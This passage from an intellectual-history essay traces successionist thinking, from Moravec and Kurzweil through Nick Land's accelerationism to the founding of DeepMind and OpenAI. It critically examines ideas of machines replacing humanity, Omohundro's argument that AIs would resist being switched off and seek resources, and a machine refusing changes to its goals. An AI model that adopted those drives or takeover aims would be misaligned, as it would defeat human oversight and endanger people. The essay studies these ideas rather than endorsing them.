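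Moravec had better evidence that hardware mattered. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but AI researchers were stuck with machines of about 1 MIPS. When their computers began to improve after 1990, so did programs that read text, recognised speech and drove cars. He predicted that cheap machines would reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, in the 2020s, which was close. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, can perform about 80 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. But the versatile household robots he expected by 2010 did not arrive on time, because they also needed software, training data and good hands, which his calculation left out.

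### Minsky's children and Vinge's avalanche

Marvin Minsky of MIT was a far more established figure. He was among the researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which many people regard as the start of AI as a field (Harris, 2022, *The History of AI Rights Research*). In his 1994 *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky answered the title's question: "Yes, but they will be our children."

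Minsky reached this conclusion through medicine. He argued that doctors already replace worn-out organs and will eventually have to replace brains too, because a brain that lived for centuries would run out of capacity. He thought the amount to copy was manageable. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed many experiments and found none in which people stored more than about 2 bits a second for any length of time. At that rate, a century of learning for twelve hours a day comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. This limit applies to what people could later recall in memory tests. Minsky guessed that skills such as painting or skiing have similar limits, but admitted he had no well-founded estimates.

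Minsky argued that if we replace our brains part by part, we turn ourselves into machines, so it makes little sense to ask whether machines will replace us. That argument holds for people who undergo the operation, but not for "mind-children" that engineers build from scratch. His closing appeal covers both. He said that we owe our minds to all the creatures that struggled and died in evolution, and that we must not let their work go to waste. But those creatures were trying to eat and reproduce, not to produce minds, so it is hard to see how we could owe it to them to build robots.

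Minsky also polled several audiences and found that at least three-quarters seemed to think life was already long enough. His scientist friends mostly wanted to live centuries longer. The audiences' attitude worried him, and he wondered whether people who felt they had little to lose might be dangerous.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was less optimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He relied on Good's argument that intelligent machines would design more intelligent ones, and his paper did much to popularise the word "singularity". Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in several ways, including through links between people and computers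 so close that the users would be considered superhuman. He based his date largely on the steady improvement in hardware. No generally superhuman machine existed when the thirty years ended in 2023, though Vinge had also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030.

Vinge thought that competition made the singularity unavoidable, since any group that held back would lose out to one that didn't. But he also thought people could still choose the conditions in which it began, and he compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off. He hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safer way to begin than building a separate machine. Even if superintelligence is inevitable, who builds it, how they build it, and what goals it has may still matter a great deal.

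### The extropians

In 1988 Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, founded the magazine *Extropy* with a law student who wrote as T. O. Morrow. Extropy was their name for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. It covered intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve. By the early 1990s More's principles for the movement were Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. By these principles, an extropian should want an unlimited lifespan and a better mind, expect technology to supply them, and trust voluntary cooperation and markets more than governments. In a 1998 revision More replaced Spontaneous Order with Open Society and added Rational Thinking and Self-Direction.

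Extropians wanted to become posthuman themselves, so most were closer to the merge than to successionism. They regularly discussed uploading, and Filiss's essay cites four *Extropy* articles on minds in computers from 1992 to 1994, one by Moravec. In another of the four, "If Uploads Come First", the economist Robin Hanson argued that anyone who could copy a skilled worker cheaply would do so, and that competition among the copies would push wages down towards the cost of running them. Uploading might therefore give people very long lives without making most of them rich.

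The movement also ran an email list, which started in 1991 and probably mattered more than the magazine. Contributors included Hanson, Bostrom, the Swedish computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Hal Finney, a cryptographer who later received the first bitcoin payment. Hanson and Yudkowsky went on to share a blog, and Bostrom and Sandberg worked together at Oxford. The critics who coined the term TESCREAL treat these connections as evidence of a single ideology. The members argued constantly, though, and some later took opposite sides on whether advanced AI was likely to kill everyone.

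Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to give the subject a more academic footing. On 23 March that year, in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Bostrom (1998) told the extropians that the first issue of the association's *Journal of Transhumanism* was out and contained Moravec's hardware paper. The same year an international group that included Bostrom, Pearce, More and Sandberg wrote the Transhumanist Declaration. Its seventh clause advocates "the well-being of all sentience", including artificial intellects, humans and non-human animals.

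Under the clause, an AI's welfare counts if the AI can feel, and most people would probably accept that an AI that can suffer shouldn't be tortured. But the clause does not say that AIs should take our place. People can care about the welfare of dogs, or of neighbours who are happier than they are, without giving up their homes to them. A successionist must also assume that AIs would have more or better experiences than we do, and that we should produce the best experiences even if that means giving up our own existence.

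### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these ideas to a much wider public. He had built electronic keyboards and reading machines for blind people before he wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His law of accelerating returns holds that progress grows exponentially because technologists use each generation of technology to build the next.

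In a 2001 essay he gave a simple mathematical model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the power of those computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*, which together give *W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*).

This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the doubling time shrink. But the result depends on the first assumption. If computing power grew only with the square root of knowledge, because ideas get harder to find, knowledge would grow roughly as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. The model shows what follows if returns don't diminish, but we can learn whether they do only from the historical record.

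Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that a fixed sum could buy through the twentieth century, across mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and found that the number grew faster than exponentially. He used this trend to predict that a computer would pass as human in conversation by 2029. He set the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. In *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024), he kept both dates. He also predicted that tiny machines in the bloodstream will connect our brains to computers in the 2030s, and that the biological part of our thinking will gradually become insignificant.

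Critics of such forecasts mainly object that many processes that look exponential are really S-curves, which level off as they approach a limit. The two are almost indistinguishable early on. For example, an S-curve that starts by doubling every year is only about 1 per cent below a pure exponential when it reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling. That gap is too small to notice in real data, yet a pure exponential would hit the ceiling in under seven more years.

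Kurzweil accepts that any one technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over when improvement in the old one slows. Moravec supports the same argument with the history of chips. In the mid-1970s engineers warned that chips were near their limits, but progress sped up. Similar warnings returned in 1996, and he correctly expected the industry to overcome those limits too. This history is good evidence against claims that a particular obstacle must be the last one, but it doesn't show that a replacement will always come. Replacements have also become more expensive to develop. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

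Exponential growth in computing power need not produce exponential growth in intelligence either. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated it turns out to be, which slows progress however fast computers get. Their argument is strongest against plans to copy the brain and much weaker against training machines on examples, which doesn't require knowing how brains work.

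### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky began as a more enthusiastic believer than Kurzweil. In "Staring into the Singularity", which he wrote in 1996 at seventeen, he declared that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are" and that any problems after that were for the smarter thing to solve. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build it.

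Yudkowsky later set out his reasoning in a series of autobiographical posts from 2008. When he was young, he thought that if there is a right thing to do, a superintelligence would discover it and therefore do it, and would understand it better than we could. If there is no right thing, he thought, nothing matters and we lose nothing by trying. He concluded that we should build the superintelligence in either case.

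Both halves of the argument fail. A person can know what is right and not do it, as con artists often do. And even if the universe contains no objective morality, people still care whether they and their children live, so they have a lot to lose. In "My Childhood Death Spiral", he traced the mistake to his admiration for intelligence, which he had come to see as the source of everything good.

By his own account, Yudkowsky changed his mind because he worked on the engineering. Around 2000 he started to think full-time about how to give an AI a morality, and later wrote that his reasons for starting hardly mattered. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he already argued that programmers would have to design an AI's goals with care. But he was still patching his old plan, and described this period as "fighting a rearguard action against the truth".

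The plan collapsed in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and asked what a machine built that way would have done. By then he had begun to think of an AI as an optimisation process, a system that steers the world towards whatever its goals rank highest. Nothing in such a system makes it check whether its goals are good. If the goals leave out something people value, the machine will sacrifice it whenever doing so helps achieve them, and a more intelligent machine will do this more thoroughly.

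These posts are recollections written at least six years after the events, and Yudkowsky had an interest in presenting the change as a lesson in rationality. But the earlier texts broadly support his account. The 1996 essay has almost nothing about what goals the machine will have, while the 2001 book is almost entirely about that question. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) proposed that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

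Yudkowsky still expected and hoped for a posthuman future, but he no longer believed that intelligence brings goodness, and this divided him from Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that no purely technical safeguard could contain a greater intelligence. He thought the best protection was to promote liberty and tolerance now, since the machines would develop from our society and reflect its values. Yudkowsky thought that a machine would reflect only the goals its builders managed to give it, and that nobody yet knew how to give it the right ones.

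## Nick Land and the accelerationism of the 1990s

Nick Land, a young philosophy lecturer at the University of Warwick in England, agreed with Moravec and Vinge that machines would soon overtake people, but he based this on a theory of capitalism rather than on forecasts about hardware. Unlike the extropians, who planned to live for centuries, he predicted that nobody would survive. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* calls his thinking the much darker British cousin of extropianism.

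### Accelerating the process

Land starts from a passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) in which the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari ask what a revolutionary should do about capitalism. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wonder whether to go further into the market instead and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credit to Nietzsche.

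Deleuze and Guattari call the process deterritorialization, in which people and things come loose from the places and customs that held them. A peasant family, for example, may have farmed the same lord's land for generations. When the lord fences the fields to raise sheep for wool, the family moves to a city and works for whoever pays. Capitalism similarly uproots anything that can be given a price. But Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism also holds the process back, because it relies on families, police and states to keep order. They suspected the process could go far enough to destroy capitalism.

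The passage consists mostly of questions, and its main suggestion begins with "perhaps", but Land took it as an instruction. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* explains that he also dropped the idea that anything lies beyond capitalism, since in his view capital has absorbed every attempt to steer the process past it. In a later essay, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he quotes an 1848 speech in which Marx supported free trade because it would hasten the revolution. Marx expected the workers to win that revolution, but Land thinks there is nothing for them to win, because he considers intensifying capitalism and destroying it the same thing.

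He explains the process with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Negative feedback counteracts change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a room that is too warm and on in one that is too cold. Positive feedback amplifies change, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks commerce and industry form a positive loop. A mill owner who sells cloth at a profit buys better looms, which make cheaper cloth, which brings in more profit. If the mill grows by 10 per cent a year, it is 117 times its original size after fifty years.

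Most self-reinforcing loops soon stop, as when a fire runs out of wood or a mill runs out of customers. Land accepts this in "Teleoplexy" (2014), an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's accelerationist collection *#ACCELERATE#*, where he says that explosions can last only "in the most radically anomalous cases". His argument therefore depends on capitalism being one of those cases. Two centuries of economic growth are some evidence that it is, but people did the work and the buying throughout, whereas Land expects the loop to continue without them.

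### Humans as temporary parts

Land adds that the loop produces intelligence. Competition rewards firms that calculate and control better, so markets "learn to manufacture intelligence", as he puts it in his 1994 talk *Meltdown*. At first only people can do this work, but they need wages and sleep, so each firm has a reason to replace them with machines as soon as it can. The owners can't stop this either, because they keep their position only while they maximise profit. Land therefore calls man "a problem, drag", and the talk's most famous sentence is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." In his later essay he calls mankind capital's "temporary host, not its master", which gives humans much the same role as Musk's bootloader comparison does.

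Land calls everything that people do to keep control the Human Security System, and he sides with whatever it is meant to keep out. The system includes governments and police, but also the family and the sense of having a self. Triple Ampersand (2025) describes it as a kind of negative feedback that always pushes toward balance.

The strangest version of the theory is in "Machinic Desire" (1993). Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* quotes its claim that the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to build itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. Taken literally, this means that a later event causes an earlier one. "Teleoplexy" contains a more sober version. Investors pay today for profits they expect later, so products that don't exist yet already affect where money and workers go. For example, a company may build data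 centres for an AI that nobody has made. This version doesn't require the future to cause the past, because investors act on what they expect now and would spend the same money even if the AI never arrived.

Crónica's *El capitalismo... ¿cobró conciencia y usa la IA?* (2026) explains that Land claims only that capital organises itself, learns and expands, which doesn't require it to be conscious. The article also traces his theory to Marx's idea of a general intellect. Marx thought that production would come to depend more on society's shared knowledge and less on wage labour, and that this would undermine capitalism. Land agrees that knowledge plays a growing role but thinks the intelligence belongs to capital.

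Land's argument is weakest where it moves from replacing workers to replacing humanity. A firm without workers still needs customers. Land expects firms to do without human consumers too, which is at least conceivable, since a chip maker could sell to a robot maker whose robots mine the materials for chips. But somebody owns those firms, and owners usually want to spend some of the profits on themselves. People would disappear from this economy completely only if machines or companies came to own themselves. Land mostly leaves out how that might happen, while Moravec described bankrupt companies whose space divisions carry on without them.

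### Warwick and hyperstition

According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), Land gave the "Meltdown" talk at ten in the morning, and most of his audience had been at a rave the night before. In 1995 he and the philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, at Warwick. Its members mixed philosophy with science fiction, the occult and jungle, a fast kind of electronic dance music. According to Spike Art Magazine, they eventually took a lot of amphetamines. The critic Mark Fisher and the musician Steve Goodman, who records as Kode9, were in or around the group. Plant left, Land took over, and the university expelled the group. Land resigned in the late 1990s, had some kind of breakdown and later moved to Shanghai.

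The CCRU's most useful idea was hyperstition. Its website, quoted in *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops*, defined the term in four parts: an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", a fiction that works as a time-travelling device, an intensifier of coincidences, and a "call to the Old Ones" (monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories). The first part does not depend on the other three.

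The novelist William Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in 1982, and in *Neuromancer* (1984) he described a computer network that users enter with their minds. Programmers read the novel and wanted to build something like it. In 1988 the software company Autodesk began a virtual-reality project named Cyberspace, and by the mid-1990s journalists and politicians were using the word for the internet. Gibson's novel then looked like a forecast, but it had helped bring about part of what it described by inspiring readers to work on it.

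However, engineers had been connecting distant computers since 1969 for reasons that had nothing to do with Gibson, and the internet they built looks very little like the one he imagined. Stories about jetpacks inspired engineers too, but jetpacks never became a common way to travel. Hyperstition is a good name for the way fiction can direct people's efforts. Similarly, a false rumour that a bank is failing comes true if enough depositors act on it. Neither the influence of fiction nor a bank run gives us a reason to think that the future causes events in the present.

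### A name, and a version for the left

Land didn't call any of this accelerationism. The British critic Benjamin Noys coined the term in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) to criticise French theorists of the 1970s who he thought wanted "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better". The Australian philosopher Vincent Lê notes in his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026) that Noys explicitly connected the term with Land only in a second book, in 2014. e-flux reports that Noys compared the position to *la politique du pire*, the politics of wanting things to get worse. Making things worse is a bad plan for anyone who hopes something better will follow, since people in a crisis may turn to a dictator instead. That objection doesn't apply to Land, who wasn't hoping for anything better for people.

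In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to claim acceleration for the left in "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They criticised left-wing activists for retreating into local projects and street protest, and wanted a politics at ease with "abstraction, complexity, globality, and technology". They argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back, because companies fought over patents and sold slightly better gadgets instead of using automation to shorten everyone's working week. One of their models was Cybersyn, a computer network that Chile's socialist government built in the early 1970s to try to coordinate state-owned industry.

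Land replied that they had drawn "a wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. He wrote that anything that can keep speeding society up is capital by its nature, so an anti-capitalist acceleration is impossible. This makes his conclusion true by definition. Under that definition, the US Defense Department was capital when it paid for the network that became the internet. The definition doesn't help us find out whether governments or markets develop technology faster, which we would still want to know.

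Land was right that left-wing accelerationism wouldn't last. Srnicek and Williams dropped the label in their next book, and in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) finds that very few left-wing accelerationists remain.

### The Dark Enlightenment

By then Land had moved to the far right. In March 2012 he began publishing "The Dark Enlightenment" in instalments on a blog. It drew on the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who had blogged as Mencius Moldbug and wanted to replace democracy with a state run like a company. e-flux's *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* credits Land with giving their movement, neoreaction, a philosophical depth its other writers couldn't supply.

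La Verità's *Per salvare l'Occidente, Nick Land vuole rendere realtà la fantascienza* summarises the argument that democracy holds back capitalism, because governments redistribute money and so preserve things that competition would have destroyed. Land compares the voters who depend on this money to zombies. In this account, the arrangement is protected by the Cathedral, Yarvin's name for the universities and media that he thinks enforce a faith in equality. Land preferred small high-technology city-states run by chief executives with absolute power, according to Infobae's *Nick Land, filósofo inglés* (2026).

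Several instalments are about race. Land presents belief in hereditary racial differences as a heresy that the Cathedral suppresses. He also contrasts American inner cities, which he describes as ruined by drugs and crime, with Shanghai, Taipei, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says that violence drove respectable residents out to the suburbs. He leaves out that the US government discriminated against black neighbourhoods for decades by refusing to insure mortgages there, and that murders in New York fell from more than 2,200 in 1990 to about 420 in 2012 under elected governments. Taipei is also an awkward example for an argument against democracy, because Taiwan has directly elected its president since 1996 and makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

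Lê thinks Land's revolutionary youth and his later politics share one motive, a wish to attack human self-importance. That may explain his contempt for voters. It doesn't explain his writing on race very well, because somebody who thinks all humans slow things down has little reason to care how they rank, except perhaps as a means of speeding things up.

### Can a feedback loop have an aim?

Land writes of capital that "its only purpose is itself" and that it "grows in order to grow". He calls the process "inherently nihilistic" because it appeals to nothing beyond itself. In "Meltdown" he uses "teleonomy", a biologists' term for things that seem purposeful although nobody planned them, such as a finch's beak.

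Positive feedback by itself makes a thing grow but doesn't give it an aim. One way to tell whether a system has an aim is to block it and see whether it adjusts. A thermostat keeps the heating on for longer when somebody opens a window, so it has an aim in a very thin sense. A fire grows by positive feedback, but it doesn't adjust to get past a river that blocks it.

Markets show more sign of having an aim than fires do, because they find ways around obstacles. If a country taxes factories, some owners move elsewhere, and if oil becomes expensive, buyers find substitutes. But the aim is profit, and what is profitable depends on what people want and what the law allows. Investors who fund chips also fund cigarettes and cruise ships. When governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to selling others. So capitalism may have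 something like an aim, but that aim includes building machine intelligence only while doing so is profitable.

Land could give up the language of aims and keep his forecast, since a process can be destructive without having an aim. He would then need to show that competition will keep pushing in the same direction and that nobody will manage to stop it, which is a claim about politics. His evidence is that capital has outlasted its opponents so far. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani complains about positions that are immunised against reasons, and he understandably directs this at Land. Land's theory treats anyone who argues for slowing down as another part of the Human Security System, which doesn't refute their argument.

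### Does intelligence choose its own goal?

In 2012 Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, care only about making paperclips. Yudkowsky had reached a similar view when he abandoned his early plans. Land rejected the thesis on his blog *Xenosystems*, with two main arguments.

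The first starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and improve itself. Land concludes that these are the only goals that matter and that intelligence ultimately wants more intelligence. But wanting something as a means is different from wanting it for its own sake. A woman who learns to drive so that she can visit her mother hasn't made driving her purpose in life. The paperclip machine would likewise study and expand only to make paperclips, and would stop studying when more study would mean fewer paperclips.

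Competition between machines may not save Land's argument, because it removes those that spend too early, whatever their goals, and leaves those that delay spending, which can have various goals. Suppose one machine reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends half its surplus on paperclips and grows by 5 per cent. After a century the first is about 105 times as large as the second and can probably control it. But a machine built to make paperclips could also reinvest everything for a century and make its paperclips afterwards.

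Land calls his second argument the will-to-think. Suppose a pill would make you far more intelligent but might change your values. A believer in orthogonality may refuse it to protect those values. Land responds that you need to think as well as possible to decide whether refusing is wise, so thinking has to come first. *Book Review Xenosystems*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says this defeats the less technical versions of orthogonality, which assume that intelligence should serve the values people already have. Those values apply to the real world only after people have thought about them and revised them. The reviewer adds that the more technical versions are mostly about artificial minds, and rejects Bostrom's formulation on separate grounds.

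The review seems right about human values. Most people have changed their minds about something important after thinking harder, and are glad they did. But a parent could reasonably refuse a pill that was likely to end their love for their children, without needing a more intelligent successor to approve the decision. A machine that knows exactly what it wants can also refuse a change to its goals. Land has a good argument for thinking more, but it doesn't show that every mind that thinks more will end up wanting the same thing.

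### Land's return

Land became much better known in 2025, when Conrad Flynn discussed him on Tucker Carlson's show. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* quotes Flynn saying that Land talks about communicating with Satan. Flynn also claimed that Land had great influence on the technology industry. When Compact's interviewer asked Land about this, he said he had "no idea" and wasn't in regular contact with anyone there. He then said that Flynn had it backwards, because "that stuff is coming back to us" from the future. No evidence could count against this answer, since it is compatible with engineers having read Land and with their never having read him.

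Journalists have been more confident about Land's influence. Crónica names Musk and the investor Peter Thiel among those who have taken up Land's ideas, and The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) associates the idea behind Musk's bootloader remark with Land. Musk's remark does resemble Land's thinking, but he could have found the same idea in Moravec or Kurzweil. Land's influence on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is clearer, since Andreessen has listed him as a "patron saint", and effective accelerationists share Land's picture of technology and capital as a single machine. Even Yarvin, who is usually mentioned alongside Land, first met him only in February 2026, according to Wikiwand's *Nick Land*.

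Lê's essay of June 2026 carefully distinguishes Land from two groups who now use the word "accelerationism". White supremacists use it for terrorism meant to bring down society, and the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 put it in a heading of his manifesto. Technologists use it for the belief that markets and machines can solve any problem. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the techno-capital machine "works for us", whereas Land thinks that we work for it, and only until it can replace us. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes Lê's judgement that Land finds this prospect joyous and that all we can contribute is to get out of the way.

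Lê says that both the racists and the technologists have accelerationism wrong. He is right that neither group wants what Land wanted in the 1990s, although "The Dark Enlightenment" makes Land look closer to the racists than he was then. But the technologists can accept Land's description of a self-reinforcing machine and disagree with him about whom it benefits. Lê explains Land's joy by saying that people learn from death that the universe doesn't revolve around them, but people can accept that and still hope that their grandchildren outlive them.

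## The idea reaches the AI companies, 2005 to 2019

### Cosmists and Terrans

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected people to fight a world war over whether to build machines that would succeed humanity. He called these machines artilects, short for artificial intellects. In his book *The Artilect War* (2005), Cosmists want to build them and Terrans want to stop the Cosmists. He had thought of the two camps by August 1997, when Hal Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* described them to the extropians and compared de Garis's forecast with Moravec's.

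*The Artilect War*, a conference paper by de Garis with the same title as the book, says Cosmists believe that humanity's destiny is to be a "stepping stone to the creation of a higher form of being". They treat building artilects as a religion for scientists, and say that curiosity, profit and military rivalry make it impossible to stop. Terrans reply that the Cosmists are risking everyone's lives, not just their own. A third camp, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. Terrans would treat Cyborgs as enemies too, because a brain with enough machinery attached is hardly different from an artilect.

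De Garis also estimated how far artilects would surpass us. He calculated that a brain processes at most about 10¹⁶ bits a second, since it has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections that carry at most 10 bits a second. A hand-held machine that stored one bit on every atom could process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many. He expected storage that dense by about 2020. A 128-gigabyte phone sold that year held about a trillion bits, roughly a trillionth of what he predicted. He acknowledged that speed isn't intelligence, since the best supercomputers of his day were close to his figure for the brain and still weren't intelligent.

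He thought the Terrans would have to attack before the artilects became too clever to defeat, and that the Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. He predicted billions of deaths by extending a graph of war deaths, from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. But no war in the sixty years after the Second World War killed as many people as either world war, so the trend had ended long before he published. He had slightly better evidence that people would disagree about building artilects. When he asked his audiences whether humanity should build them despite the risk of extinction, they usually split about evenly, though people who attend talks on this subject aren't typical of the public.

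De Garis was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 small neural networks. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Hugo de Garis*, calls him a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" for building brains while warning that doing so may destroy the world. Several founders of AI companies would later build AI while giving similar warnings.

### How the founders met

The founders seem to have picked up the idea mostly from one another, often at conferences. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute helped start an annual Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, with Peter Thiel's support. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind, both spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco. According to *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of AI by the journalist Cade Metz, they went largely to meet Thiel, and Hassabis caught his attention at a party by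 talking about chess. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors, though his investment doesn't show that he believed machines would replace people or that he wanted them to.

Musk first took up the idea as a warning. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes a conversation between Musk and Hassabis at Musk's rocket factory in 2012. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ended civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to the list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

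By January 2015 many of the people writing about machine intelligence and the people building it knew one another. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a conference he helped organise in Puerto Rico that month. The guests included Vinge, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, Hassabis, Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI later that year. Richard Sutton gave a speech in favour of what Tegmark calls digital utopianism, the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Tegmark traces the view to Moravec and Kurzweil, and considers its most influential supporter to be Larry Page, the Google co-founder who had hired Kurzweil in 2012.

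### Page and Musk

Page and Musk had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. They argued about AI repeatedly, and one argument became famous because Page called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours his own species. Three accounts of it differ in important ways.

Tegmark, who was there, dates the argument to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his wife gave in the Napa Valley, and says it lasted into the early morning while a growing crowd listened. Page argued that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. He thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people didn't try to stop or enslave digital minds. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

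Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, also in Napa. In his version, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, since that would only be the next stage of evolution. He also asked why a consciousness copied into a machine would be any less valuable. Musk replied that he was pro-human.

Musk gave his own account under oath on 28 April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. He placed the conversation with Page in 2015, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He testified that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" (*Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, The Indian Express).

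Tegmark's date is probably right for the argument he describes, because he gives the exact day and published only two years later. SSC Podcast (2024) quotes a Business Insider article that also puts the argument in 2015, at a celebration of Musk's 44th birthday. Musk was born on 28 June, so a party three weeks late would fit both accounts. Isaacson may have got the year wrong, or the two men may have had much the same argument twice.

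The accounts also differ about what Page believed. As with the Transhumanist Declaration, valuing conscious machines doesn't commit anyone to accepting human extinction. In Tegmark's account, Page expects a good outcome, but Tegmark doesn't say whether it includes humans surviving. The Nation repeats a report that Page expected humans to merge with machines eventually, and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won. So Page very likely welcomed digital successors. The only source for the claim that he would have accepted everyone's death is Musk, a plaintiff whose case benefited from the story.

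### Why Musk and Altman founded OpenAI

Musk told the jury that "the reason OpenAI exists" is that Page called him a speciesist. He said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and concluded that it was an open-source nonprofit. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an "oft-told story".

The dates don't support it very well. Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind at the end of 2013, and told Hassabis that Page shouldn't control the future of AI. After the sale he attended the only meeting of a safety council that Google had agreed to, and decided it was worthless. He met President Obama in May 2015 to ask for regulation. All of this happened before 18 July.

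Emails made public by the lawsuit show that on 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". On 24 June he sent a plan for a laboratory, and Musk agreed to all of it. If Tegmark's date for the quarrel is right, OpenAI was already being planned by then, so the quarrel may have made Musk more determined but can't have given him the idea. If Isaacson's date is right, the quarrel could have led to OpenAI, though more than two years and several other disappointments with Google came between the two.

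Altman also had his own reasons. Before OpenAI existed, he wrote two posts on why people should fear machine intelligence and what to do about it. The LessWrong page *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints them. According to Isaacson, he and Musk decided over dinner in Palo Alto that many competing AI systems would be safer than a few owned by large corporations, because the systems would keep one another in check. They don't seem to have worried much that competition might also make every developer rush.

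Rivalry with Google mattered at least as much as philosophy. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent. By his account, his friendship with Page ended because he recruited Sutskever, whom Google's founders were trying to keep, and Page never spoke to him again.

The nonprofit form was less settled than Musk's story suggests. PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about emails, written before the founding, on whether a standard for-profit company would be better. In 2017 Musk wanted to be chief executive with majority control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that Musk wanted that control to pass to his children when he died. Altman was defending himself, so his testimony needs as much caution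 as Musk's. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it didn't have to decide what Page had said at a party.

### Musk's bootloader, 2014 to 2019

In early August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter. In a second post he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", adding that this was unfortunately "increasingly probable". A blog post from the time, also titled *Superintelligence*, calls this a succinct summary of Bostrom's argument.

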